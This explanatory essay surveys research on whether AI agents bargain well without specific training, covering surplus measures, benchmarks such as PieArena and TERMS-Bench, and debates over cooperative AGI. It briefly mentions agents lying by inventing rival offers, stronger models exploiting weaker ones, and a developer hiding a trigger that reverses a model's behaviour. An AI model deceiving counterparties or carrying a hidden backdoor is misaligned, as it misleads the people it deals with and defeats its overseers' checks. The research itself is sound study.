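# Whether capable AI agents will bargain and trade well without being trained for it

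## What bargaining well means, and what counts as training for it

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They write software, search the web, fill in forms and send messages. Some of these tasks involve another party who wants something different, so the agent has to bargain.

Suppose an agent trained to reason, write code and use tools has to buy a used bicycle from a stranger online. Nobody has rewarded it for getting a good price, but it may still do well because haggling draws on reading, arithmetic and planning that it learned for other purposes. The by-product view is that such general training is enough. According to the commercial-training view, developers will reward agents for the outcomes of deals once doing so is profitable, whatever general training provides. Testing either view requires defining what it means to bargain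 well and what counts as being trained for it.

### Reservation price, surplus and share

Suppose the buyer could get a similar bicycle from a shop for $60. That is the buyer's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), meaning what a party gets if the talks fail. The seller's BATNA is to sell to a dealer for $40. These alternatives set each party's reservation price, the worst price they would accept, at $60 for the buyer and $40 for the seller. On its *reservation price* page, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to list their plausible alternatives, put a value on each and pick the best before deciding where to walk away. If a deal has several terms, the reservation price may be a package, such as the worst combination of salary, benefits and responsibilities that someone would accept in a job.

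Any price between $40 and $60 leaves both parties better off than walking away. Negotiation scholars call this range the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. If the buyer's limit were $35, the zone would be empty and no amount of skill could produce a deal that suited both. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate cases adapted from business school courses, excludes the end points from the zone. A buyer who pays exactly $60 gains nothing, and may prefer to leave because dealing with a stranger takes effort and carries some risk.

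Say the two settle on $45. The buyer's surplus, how much more the deal is worth to the buyer than the BATNA, is $15, and the seller's is $5. The joint surplus is the sum, $20, and the buyer's share is 15/20, or 0.75. In general, a party's surplus is *u* − *b*, where *u* is the deal's value to that party and *b* is the value of its BATNA. The party's share is its surplus divided by the joint surplus.

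A price of $55 would have reversed the shares and left the joint surplus at $20. When price is the only term, one party's gain is always the other's loss, so bargaining consists of value claiming, which means getting a larger share for oneself.

### Deals with more than one term

Value creation means finding terms that enlarge the joint surplus. Suppose the seller is now a repair shop that can add fast delivery and a long warranty. Delivery is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the shop $3. The warranty is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the shop $6. The possible packages, leaving aside the price of the bicycle, are as follows.

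| Package | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery alone | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Warranty alone | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Both in full | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Halfway on both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Meeting halfway on both terms loses nine tenths of the possible gain, even though it looks fair. The parties do best with full delivery and no warranty, and they can use the price to divide the gain. If the buyer pays $5 extra for delivery, the buyer is $3 better off and the shop $2. The Program on Negotiation describes good negotiators as looking for differences across issues and trading on them. This is difficult because neither side can see the other's valuations, so each has to infer them from questions, offers and refusals.

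Parties can also trade on different beliefs. In one of the PieArena cases, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm. The invention's value depends on whether a regulator approves it, and the inventor is optimistic while the firm is doubtful. Suppose the inventor puts the chance of approval at 50% and the firm puts it at 10%. A bonus of $100, payable only on approval, is then worth $50 to the inventor in expectation and costs the firm $10, so both can gain by moving money from the upfront payment to the bonus.

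Creating and claiming can conflict. With the bicycle included, the joint surplus is $25 under delivery alone and $20.50 under the halfway package. A buyer who takes 90% of the $20.50 gets $18.45, which is less than the $18.75 they would get by taking 75% of the $25. An agent that pushes hard for its share and never explores the other terms can therefore leave its own side worse off.

### Four measures of bargaining well

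Studies of AI negotiators report four measures that are easy to confuse. The first is how often the agent closes a deal when a deal is possible. The second is how much of the attainable joint surplus the parties create, which Zhu and colleagues express as the joint surplus divided by the largest that the case allows. The third is the agent's own share of the surplus. The fourth is whether the agent refuses bad deals, which includes walking away when the zone of possible agreement is empty.

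A bargainer can err by rejecting an offer that beats its best alternative to a deal (its BATNA) or by accepting one that falls short of it. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* calls accepting bad deals the agreement trap, and traces it to the wish to justify effort already spent or to keep the other side's goodwill. It says people walk away from good deals because they assume that one party's gain must be the other's loss, which Max Bazerman calls the "mythical fixed pie". Missing a good deal is weaker evidence of poor skill than accepting a bad one, since even perfect bargainers will sometimes fail to agree when they can't see each other's limits.

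An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. A bicycle buyer that accepts any asking price up to $60 will close nearly every deal but may keep none of the surplus. A buyer that offers $41 and never raises its offer will keep 95% of the surplus if the seller accepts, but many sellers will refuse.

Real models show the same split. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had various models buy consumer products from an AI seller. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, closed 91.8% of the possible deals, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on prices closed 92.0%. On deal rate alone the two are equals. But in the deals they closed, GPT-5.4 kept 0.44 of the joint surplus and the trained model 0.84. (Liu and colleagues call the buyer's share the "bargained ratio".)

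A score that combines the deal rate with the share of surplus won can hide as much as the deal rate alone. Liu and colleagues also report an average reward, in which a failed negotiation counts as zero, and GPT-5.4 earned 0.40. A far more aggressive buyer that reached a deal in only half its negotiations, and kept 0.80 of the surplus in each deal, would earn the same average.

PieArena measures how much value models create separately from how much they claim. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic, ranked first of 13 models at claiming a share when it faced other models in deals with several terms, though its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. In deals over price alone, it ranked eleventh. When two copies of it negotiated a job offer with each other, they reached 80% of the attainable joint surplus, which also ranked eleventh; the best model reached 96%. The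 scenarios differ, which may explain part of the gap, but a single ranking of "negotiation skill" would still misplace this model for most purposes.

GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, is the clearest example of a model that was good at closing deals but bad at turning down poor ones. With extra planning prompts, it reached a deal in 96.5% of negotiations over several terms, the highest rate of the 13 models. But in about one agreement in ten, it accepted terms worse than its BATNA (what it would have had with no deal), more often than any other model.

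The ability to refuse a deal should be tested separately, because most negotiation games contain a good deal. Zhu and colleagues built a case without one. A buyer wants land with full freedom over its use, the seller will sell only if the present use continues, and neither will give up their condition at any price. Their price limits overlap, so a careless negotiator might agree on a price and ignore the conditions. The researchers had each of 232 models, drawn from nearly every chat model on one online marketplace, negotiate the case against a copy of itself six times. Only 149 walked away all six times.

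None of these four measures covers honesty. An agent may well raise its share of the surplus by inventing a rival offer, so Zhu and colleagues scored lying and reputation separately.

### Which kinds of training count

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and only some of them could teach it to bargain for a result.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. The model picks up grammar, facts and patterns of conversation, including how people in books and on forums haggle, but the developer doesn't adjust the weights according to who got the better deal.

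In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. If the examples were dialogues of skilled buyers haggling, the model might learn to bargain better, but the training would reward it for matching the dialogues, not for getting a low price.

In training on human preferences, people compare or rate the model's answers. The developer then makes well-rated answers more likely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. Liu and colleagues describe the usual targets of this training as helpfulness and safety. It may make a model worse at bargaining, because a model that learned to please the person it is talking to can carry that habit into a conversation with a seller. Liu and colleagues link excessive politeness in negotiation to this kind of tuning.

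Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the human rating with a result that a computer can check. In mathematics the check is whether the final answer is correct, and in programming it is whether the code passes its tests. A price is just as easy to check. If *B* is the buyer's limit, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the final price, Liu and colleagues give their buyer a reward of

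(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

for a completed deal. In the bicycle example this is (60 − 45) / 20, or 0.75, the same as the buyer's share. The formula also covers cases with no good deal. If the buyer's limit is $40 and the seller's cost is $60, a purchase at $60 earns −1, while walking away earns 0, so the training teaches the model to leave.

From here on, "specific bargaining training" means reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the outcome of a negotiation or trade. This includes RLVR on prices and rewarding an agent for the profit of a simulated shop. RLVR on mathematics or code is general training, even if the algorithm is the same, because the reward does not depend on a negotiation or trade. Pretraining and ordinary preference training are also general. Training a model to imitate haggling dialogues is a borderline case. It does not count as specific bargaining training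 because it rewards no outcome, but it does aim at bargaining, so a model that has had it is not a clean test of the by-product view.

A scaffold doesn't count as training because it doesn't change the model's weights. It consists of instructions, memory and planning steps that developers place around the model. PieArena's scaffold adds two private steps before each message. The model first summarises the offers so far and guesses what the other side cares about, then drafts a plan and a candidate package. In a test on 12 models, the summary step alone significantly raised the joint surplus for three, and both steps together did so for six.

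Scaffolds complicate the evidence when they include bargaining advice. The planning prompt in PieArena instructs the model to anchor early, meaning to open with an ambitious offer that pulls later ones towards it, and to give up what matters little to its own side in exchange for what matters more. A good result with that prompt shows that the model can follow sound bargaining advice, but only a run without the scaffold can show whether it would use the same tactics unprompted.

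### The trouble with "never trained to bargain"

The bicycle buyer at the start had never received a reward for a good price. For real models, outsiders can rarely verify that.

Part of the problem is the pretraining text, because advice on bargaining is common on the open web. The Program on Negotiation offers free articles on buying a car, on whether to make the first offer and on haggling over a television. The television article uses a list price of $1,100 and a rival's price of $900, and explains the zone of possible agreement. Whether any particular developer used those pages is unknown, but a model pretrained on a large sample of the web was almost certainly trained on similar ones.

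This is compatible with the by-product view, since pretraining is general training and whatever a model absorbs from manuals is a by-product of it. But it rules out the stronger claim that a model works out how to bargain by reasoning alone. A model may also have already seen the case it is tested on. Zhu and colleagues reduce that risk by having models play each other, so the result depends on what the opponent does and there is no fixed answer to memorise.

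Undisclosed reinforcement learning is the more serious confound. Developers seldom publish the tasks they use for reinforcement learning, and a company could include buying and selling games among thousands of others without mentioning them. Researchers who test GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5 as "untrained" negotiators can be sure only that they added no bargaining training themselves.

Comparing one model before and after training avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues measured an open-weight Qwen model (one whose weights anyone can download) before and after rewarding it for low prices. Any difference between the two versions comes from the added training. The comparison cannot show how much bargaining practice, if any, the starting model had already received from its original developer.

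The confound matters more for good results than for bad ones. If a closed model bargains well, we cannot tell from the result alone whether the cause is general ability or undisclosed practice at bargaining. If it bargains badly, its general training was not enough, even with any such practice added. Even then, the failure may come more from the model's habits than from its abilities, and a blunter instruction to hold out for a low price might make it a much better bargainer.

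## The arguments for and against bargaining skill as a by-product

The by-product view rests on a claim about what bargaining consists of. The argument goes like this:

1. Bargaining draws on simpler abilities: inferring what the other side wants, planning, arithmetic and persuasion.
2. General training improves each of these abilities.
3. A model that has them will combine them in a negotiation, even if nobody has rewarded it for the outcome of a deal.

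Buying a bicycle from the repair shop that can add delivery and a warranty takes each of these abilities. Suppose the owner mentions that a courier calls every evening anyway. The buyer has to infer that delivery costs the shop little, and check that paying $5 extra for it benefits both sides. It also has to plan, perhaps by asking for the warranty early so that it can give it up later in return for delivery, and word the offer so that the owner wants to accept. Models practise similar abilities in other work when they guess what a user means by a vague request, plan long programming tasks, solve mathematics problems and write persuasive essays.

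Bargaining may also be less demanding than other strategic tasks. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, point out that street vendors trade on rough economic intuition, without advanced mathematics. The weakest part of the by-product argument is the claim that an agent's other abilities will combine into bargaining skill without training that rewards good deals.

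### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, has described an extreme version of the by-product view. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe called it the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", the idea that "as AI scales to AGI, so will cooperative competence scale to sort of infinity". If that were true, AGIs would solve the coordination problems that people have failed to solve, and nobody would need to work on AI cooperation separately. Dafoe said the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have made the case for it.

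The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why very capable models wouldn't "just be able to think about these things" without special help. He also gave reasons why AIs might find cooperation easier than people do. They can exchange far more words than two people would have the patience for. A developer can also copy a model and show that it always accepts a certain kind of bargain, which makes its promises easier to believe. Dafoe credits Shulman with the most compelling story, in which two AIs jointly build a third. Each checks that the third has no hidden bias towards the other side, and then both let it decide.

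These mechanisms would help the parties reach a deal and create value, but they explain little about value claiming. Two super-cooperative agents would always find a price between $40 and $60 for the bicycle, but the hypothesis doesn't predict which price, so it tells a buyer little about what share of the surplus to expect.

Dafoe accepts only a weaker version of this claim. He expects "some cooperative skill developed as a byproduct of almost any development agenda for AI", but he wants researchers to invest in it early so that it arrives sooner relative to other capabilities. He also gives reasons to think that AIs might cooperate less well than people. People share a biology and much of their culture, and they want a fairly narrow range of things. An AI might have preferences that no human has, such as being happy to stake everything it owns on an even chance of doubling it. A developer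 could also hide a trigger that reverses a model's behaviour, and another party would struggle to detect it. If Dafoe is right, a model that learned to infer preferences from human writing may infer another AI's preferences less accurately than a person's.

### An early test with light prompting

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct experimental support for the by-product view. They claim that language models "naturally (i.e., with very light prompting) show high strategic capability". They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, bargain over a single item as seller and buyer. The agents took turns making offers until one of them accepted or left, and neither knew the other's limit. The researchers tested ten seller costs and ten buyer values, both ranging from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten conversations for each of the 100 pairs.

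The agents closed 91.8% of the deals in which the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, and captured 92.7% of the available joint surplus. When the buyer's value was below the seller's cost, they still closed about 5% of the time, which means at least one agent broke its own limit. The average price was close to the midpoint between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, off by 8.7% of the distance between them.

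In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues told both agents each other's limits and compared the prices with a well-known theory. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two rational parties take turns making offers and delay is costly, the price should be

*p* = *c* + (*v* − *c*)(1 − *δ*ᵦ) / (1 − *δ*ₛ*δ*ᵦ)

where *c* is the seller's cost, *v* is the buyer's value, and *δ*ₛ and *δ*ᵦ measure the seller's and buyer's patience. A *δ* of 0.9 means that a deal one round later is worth 90% as much. If both sides are equally patient, the formula gives the seller, who moves first, a share of 1/(1 + *δ*). That share should stay the same however large the surplus is.

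Deng and colleagues fixed the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value in steps to $2,900. Once the surplus was large, the seller's share settled at around 0.63, or around 0.78 when both agents were told that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. These shares imply a *δ* of 0.59 and 0.28, so the agents behaved less patiently when told to be impatient. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because *δ* was worked out from the prices themselves, and any steady share between one half and one corresponds to some *δ*. The test of the theory was whether the share stayed steady, and it roughly did.

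"Very light prompting" also understates how much instruction the agent received. The prompt described the agent as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational", told it to get the best possible price, and required it to write down a strategy before each message. It also repeated that the agent's limit was absolute, because agents in earlier versions had sometimes treated the limit as a target and compromised on it. The results show that a 2023 model could haggle competently when told to be a tough negotiator, but not how it would have haggled for a user who only asked it to buy something. Deng and colleagues expected much of this instruction to become unnecessary as models improved, which the by-product view also predicts.

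Because both agents were copies of one model, a price near the middle could mean they were equally skilled or equally weak. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the conversations as evidence of skill. But some contain obvious mistakes. In one, a seller with a cost of $1,000 refused an offer of $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer, whose limit was $1,100, walked away. Deng and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, not a conclusive evaluation of any model.

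### Doubts about whether the abilities combine

AI agents may not become good at bargaining just by acquiring the capabilities people usually associate with intelligence. A developer can train a model to excel at writing code and proofs without it ever having to divide a surplus with someone whose interests oppose its own. Such training may improve the abilities that bargaining draws on only in the forms that code and proofs require. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises a similar worry about fairness. Advanced AIs might reason their way to terms that both sides can accept, but nothing guarantees that their development will select for this kind of reasoning.

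*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) cites earlier research in which models accurately inferred what the other side cared about but failed to turn that knowledge into trades across terms. In the repair shop example, such a buyer would realise that delivery costs the shop little and still propose meeting halfway on everything. This directly challenges the by-product argument, because the models had the inference ability but got little use out of it.

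Another doubt is that even strong capabilities may not be enough for agents to bargain well. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues for a condition called "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", under which AGIs capable enough to get into costly conflicts may not be capable enough to avoid them. A conflict is costly, in Clifton's definition, if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. A war can meet this definition, and so can a failed bicycle sale if both parties would have been better off with a deal at $45.

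Clifton argues that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other's workings or build successors whose promises others can check. During that period, they might be little better than people at resolving disputes. Clifton also describes causes of conflict that could persist even among extremely capable agents, such as each side committing to demands that the other can't meet.

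Clifton's argument counts against the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis more than against the ordinary by-product view. Clifton shows that very capable agents could fail to agree, but doesn't estimate how often they would, and the argument concerns far higher stakes than a second-hand sale. Training agents specifically to bargain wouldn't necessarily help, because some of the obstacles don't depend on how an agent acquired its skill.

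### Missing skill and unused skill

A model may also know how to bargain but not do it, because it is too eager to please the other side. Dafoe separates cooperative skill from "niceness" for this reason. He told 80,000 Hours that today's models seem nice, but that people mostly use them one at a time and seldom to solve cooperation problems, so it is still unclear how skilled they are.

The untrained buyers that Liu and colleagues tested fit this argument. They often gave in to bad offers within a few turns, revealed their private limits or went over budget to secure a deal. Before training, the Qwen model tended to open with an offer close to the most it could pay. Liu and colleagues conclude that current alignment techniques, the training meant to make models behave as people want, don't "inherently endow" models with the strategic rationality that negotiation requires. *Strategic Bargaining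 in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, describes standard models as "linguistically proficient" but ineffective as economic decision-makers.

These failures could occur because the skill is missing, meaning the model can't bargain well under any instructions, or because it is unused, meaning the model can bargain well but usually doesn't. For example, a buyer whose first offer is close to its maximum price may fail to recognize that a lower offer would help, or it may recognize this but avoid low offers as rude.

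An experiment can test whether a model lacks bargaining skill or has it but doesn't use it. The researcher changes only the instructions, keeping the model's weights, the opponent and the price limits fixed. Suppose a model keeps 0.40 of the surplus when a user simply asks it to buy a bicycle. The researcher then tells it that only the price matters, not the seller's feelings. If its share rises to 0.70, the model already had the skill but wasn't using it. If the share stays at 0.40, the researcher can add tactical advice, such as opening low and conceding slowly. If the share then rises, the model can carry out good tactics but doesn't choose them on its own. If neither change raises the share, the model probably lacks the skill, although a better prompt might still bring it out.

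Researchers can also test the abilities separately by pausing a negotiation to ask the model what the other side wants most, or by asking it to advise someone else in the same position. If the model gives sound advice but gives in when it negotiates for itself, it has a skill it isn't using.

Deng and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment while developing their prompt. Their agents compromised on their limits until the researchers stressed that the limits were absolute, and after that they almost never did. Comparing two prices is trivial for a language model, so the agents very likely compromised out of habit or because they misunderstood the task.

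Training a model to bargain is a less informative test. If its results improve, the training may have taught it new tactics or only made it less polite. If they don't improve, the training may have been poor. Tabacof and Joglekar found almost no gain when they trained their smallest model to sell, but the same model improved when they tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the weights.

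For someone deploying an agent, an unused bargaining skill differs from a missing one mainly in how much work it takes to fix, since a sentence in the prompt may fix an unused skill while a missing one needs more training. An unused skill only partly supports the by-product view, because general training has produced the ability but a user who types "buy me a bicycle" will still overpay.

### The commercial-training argument

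The opposing view starts from what developers can gain. Computers can easily score deals, even those with many terms. Tabacof and Joglekar, of Fin AI Research at the customer-service software company Intercom, reward their seller based on how well it does in the final contract. They subtract small penalties for badly formatted messages and for dragging out the talks, and impose a fixed penalty of 0.3 if there is no deal. They use no human or AI judges.

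A better negotiator is also worth money. If a company's agent makes a million purchases a year, each with a joint surplus of $20, raising the agent's share from 0.60 to 0.70 would earn the company an extra $2 million a year. Tabacof and Joglekar expect language models to sell for companies and buy for customers, and they say that in such work a weak agent "concedes real value". They add that a company may prefer to train a small, cheap model for routine exchanges, even if it wins no better deals, because running a frontier model, one of the most capable available, for every exchange is expensive.

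Competition then spreads the practice. Dafoe argues that, for technology in general, once one group gains an advantage from a new tool, others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. He also expects current models' agreeable manner to fade in bargaining, because people will want agents that serve their own side. "I want my AI system not to be nice", he said of making a deal, but "a faithful delegate". He didn't say that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of deals would cause this change, and changing the prompt might be enough.

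Nobody seems to have argued for the commercial-training view at length. Parts of it appear in remarks like Dafoe's and in the introductions to technical papers. Liu, for example, argues for "a specialized training recipe" for negotiation but does not predict that companies will adopt it.

The argument also has a gap, because surplus is hard to measure in real deals. In a simulation, the researcher sets each side's limit and the value of each term. Real customers seldom state the most they would pay, let alone how many dollars a longer warranty is worth to them. Price is easy to observe, but an agent rewarded only for low prices might buy poor bicycles. Companies can still train agents in simulation, as long as the skill carries over to real deals. This doesn't show whether they have found such training worth paying for.

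### Where the two views conflict

The two views can both be true, because the by-product view is about how well agents would bargain if nobody trained them for it, and the commercial-training view is that somebody will. An untrained agent that keeps 0.60 of the surplus may bargain well by any ordinary standard, but the company in the example above could still gain $2 million a year by training it. Wiblin did not separate the two views in his questions to Dafoe. He argued that general intelligence should bring cooperative skill with it, and also that developers face commercial pressure to supply that skill because an agent without it is bad at its job.

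If the forecast comes true, the conditional claim will become harder to test. Once developers routinely reward their best models for making deals, researchers will have no frontier models without such training left to study.

The views differ on how much training specifically for bargaining adds, and on whether that gain shrinks as models improve. A strong model should gain little from practicing deals if general training is enough, but if the gain stays large, developers will have a reason to train even their best models to bargain.

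Tabacof and Joglekar measured the gain from training at four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google. Before and after training, each model acted as the seller in 1,152 negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms, with two frontier models as buyers. The best possible contract for the seller scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a failed negotiation scores −0.3. The table gives approximate results, some calculated from the published differences.

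| Size (billions of effective parameters) | Score before training | Gain at the original learning rate | Gain at the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At the original learning rate, larger models gained more from training, whereas the by-product view would suggest that they gain less. At the tripled rate, the gain was roughly level from 4.5 billion parameters upwards, and at neither rate did it shrink with size. At the top of the size range, training also raised scores more than extra parameters did. The trained 12-billion-parameter model outscored the untrained 31-billion-parameter model, which was barely better than the untrained 12-billion-parameter one.

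The results also give the by-product view some support. The untrained 12-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smallest model did after training at either of these rates, so greater general ability raised scores more than practice at selling did. But scores did not keep rising with general ability. Tabacof and Joglekar also ran two frontier models as sellers, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.50, no better than the untrained 12-billion-parameter model. That comparison is rough, because the frontier models ran under different settings and sometimes faced copies of themselves.

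The experiment can't show whether the gain shrinks in larger models. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and the largest is far smaller than a frontier model. The penalty for failing to agree also made any deal better than none, so the score doesn't measure whether a seller can refuse a bad one.

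Most kinds of evidence bear on only one of the two views, as the following table of predictions shows.

| Evidence | By-product view | Commercial-training view |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models with no specific bargaining training | They bargain better than weaker ones | No prediction |
| Untrained models against skilled people | The best models hold their own | No prediction |
| Plain requests with no tactical advice | Models need less and less coaching | No prediction |
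| Effect of specific bargaining training | Small for strong models, and shrinking | Large enough to repay its cost |
| Developers' choices | No prediction | They reward agents for deals once agents handle enough trade |

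## Does bargaining improve as models become more capable? Tests across many models

If bargaining skill comes from general ability, more capable models should bargain better. Researchers can test this by having many models negotiate under the same rules and comparing the results with a separate measure of ability. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and measured ability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Voters mostly judge ordinary answers, so the rating reflects general quality rather than bargaining skill.

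### How an item allocation game works

One of the three games Zhang and colleagues used was item allocation, in which agents divide a set of objects that they value differently. Deal or No Deal is an older game of the same type. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play it. Each player knew its own values but not the other's. The players talked for a few turns, and then each secretly submitted a list of the items it wanted. If there were enough items to satisfy both lists, each player scored the value of the items it listed. Otherwise, both scored zero.

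One example has a book, two hats and two balls.

| Item | Worth to player A | Worth to player B |
|---|---|---|
| The book | 0 | 6 |
| Each hat | 1 | 1 |
| Each ball | 4 | 1 |

The joint surplus is highest, at 16 points, when A takes both balls and B takes the book. The hats are worth the same to both players, so who gets them affects only how the players split the surplus. In the example, A took the balls and one hat for 9 points, and B took the book and the other hat for 7.

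To judge whether a stronger agent has taken more than its fair share, a Princeton senior thesis version of the study, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution as the fair division of items. This is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' surpluses. In the example, B would get both hats and each player would score 8, for a product of 64. The actual split of 9 and 7 has a product of 63, and A scored one point more than it would have under the fair division.

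The other two games were treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting. In participatory budgeting, agents decide together how to fund shared projects. The thesis uses a different standard for this game, Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays in proportion to how much it values a project.

### Stronger agents created more and took more

More capable models created more joint surplus but also took more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues found that play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

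In the item game, a stronger agent can raise the total score while lowering its partner's. Suppose two weak agents, A and B, each take a ball and a hat, and B also takes the book. A scores 5 and B scores 8, for a total of 13. If a stronger agent replaces A and wins both balls and both hats, it scores 10, and B scores 6 with only the book. The total rises to 16, but B loses 2 points.

The effect depended on the game. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable than item allocation or budgeting when agents differed in capability. In the thesis, however, the strongest signs of exploitation appeared in item allocation and diplomatic accords, so the two versions of the work don't fully agree about treaties. In the thesis's budgeting results, the difficulty of coordinating when money was scarce held agents back more than exploitation did.

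In the thesis, agents earned less in total when their interests conflicted more. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that, at high levels of competition, the results no longer rose steadily with capability. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, stronger models sometimes gained a larger advantage by forming coalitions.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

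Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested fewer models but compared them with a theoretical optimum. A retailer orders *q* units from a supplier for a total payment of *T*. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the retailer can sell it for $60. Demand averages 80 units for some retailers and 40 for others, and only the retailer knows which type it is. The expected profits are

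retailer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

supplier: *T* − 30*q*

where *D* is the demand and E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the retailer can expect to sell.

The payment only moves profit from one side to the other, so the joint surplus depends on the quantity. The best order is 80 units if average demand is 80, and 40 if it is 40. These orders create joint surpluses of about $2,160 and $960. If the parties compromise on 60 units because the supplier doesn't know whether demand is high or low, they lose about $366 of joint surplus in either case. The retailer can avoid this loss by revealing its demand, but a retailer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a supplier that knows may ask for a higher payment.

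Liang and Xu used a factorial design, testing every combination of two types of retailer, two choices of who makes the first offer and four pairs of patience levels, to separate the effects of these factors. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself 15 times in each of the 16 conditions, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The agents received the profit formulas and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose them money, but no advice on what to offer.

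The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given the other's and uses the offers it sees to update its beliefs about what it doesn't know. Two parties who played this way would agree after an average of 1.25 rounds and create all the available surplus.

The models came from three tiers: each company's flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model.

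| Tier | Joint surplus created | Contracts that lost one side money | Average rounds | Joint surplus after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |

Flagship models wasted less of the surplus and never accepted a losing contract. But they took longer to agree, and their advantage disappeared once Liang and Xu accounted for the delay.

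Most of the difference between tiers comes from two old models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which created 84.6% and 89.8% of the joint surplus. At least one side accepted a losing contract in 36.2% of the GPT-4o-mini negotiations and 20.0% of the Qwen2.5-14B ones. The third baseline model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason privately before it answers, unlike the other two. It created 98.7% of the surplus, and at least one side accepted a losing contract in 2.9% of its negotiations. The results therefore look more like a threshold that nearly all recent models have passed than a steady improvement with capability.

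The main experiment can't show whether stronger models claim a larger share of the surplus, because each model bargained against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu tested this separately by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus as the supplier and 52.3% as the retailer, so it did better overall. The stronger Claude agents also did better in Anthropic's Project Deal.

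Comparisons between companies show a less clear pattern. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% of the surplus as supplier against the other two companies' flagships, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3%. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, they created 98.7% of the joint surplus, but the retailer took 91.4% of it. Liang and Xu say that the habits of a company's models can outweigh their capability. Their results show that models in the same tier can bargain very differently, but they don't show that a less capable model beat a more capable one, because this comparison included only flagships and didn't rank them by ability.

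All nine models, including the capable ones, also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the retailer was much less patient than the supplier, the theory predicted it would get about 13% of the surplus, but the models playing retailers got 40.2%. When the supplier was the less patient one, retailers got 70.9%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%.

### Closing deals at very different prices

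A capable model may close nearly every deal and still miss out on much of the money it could have gained. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, over price alone. A computer program played the other side, following fixed rules based on a hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining style. A language model put the program's moves into words but couldn't change them. Every model therefore faced the same opponents, which makes the scores easier to compare than those from games between models.

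The table shows results for some of the models. The average share counts a missed deal as zero. The last row shows results for a simple program that always concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit.

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Average share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 |
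| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.53 |
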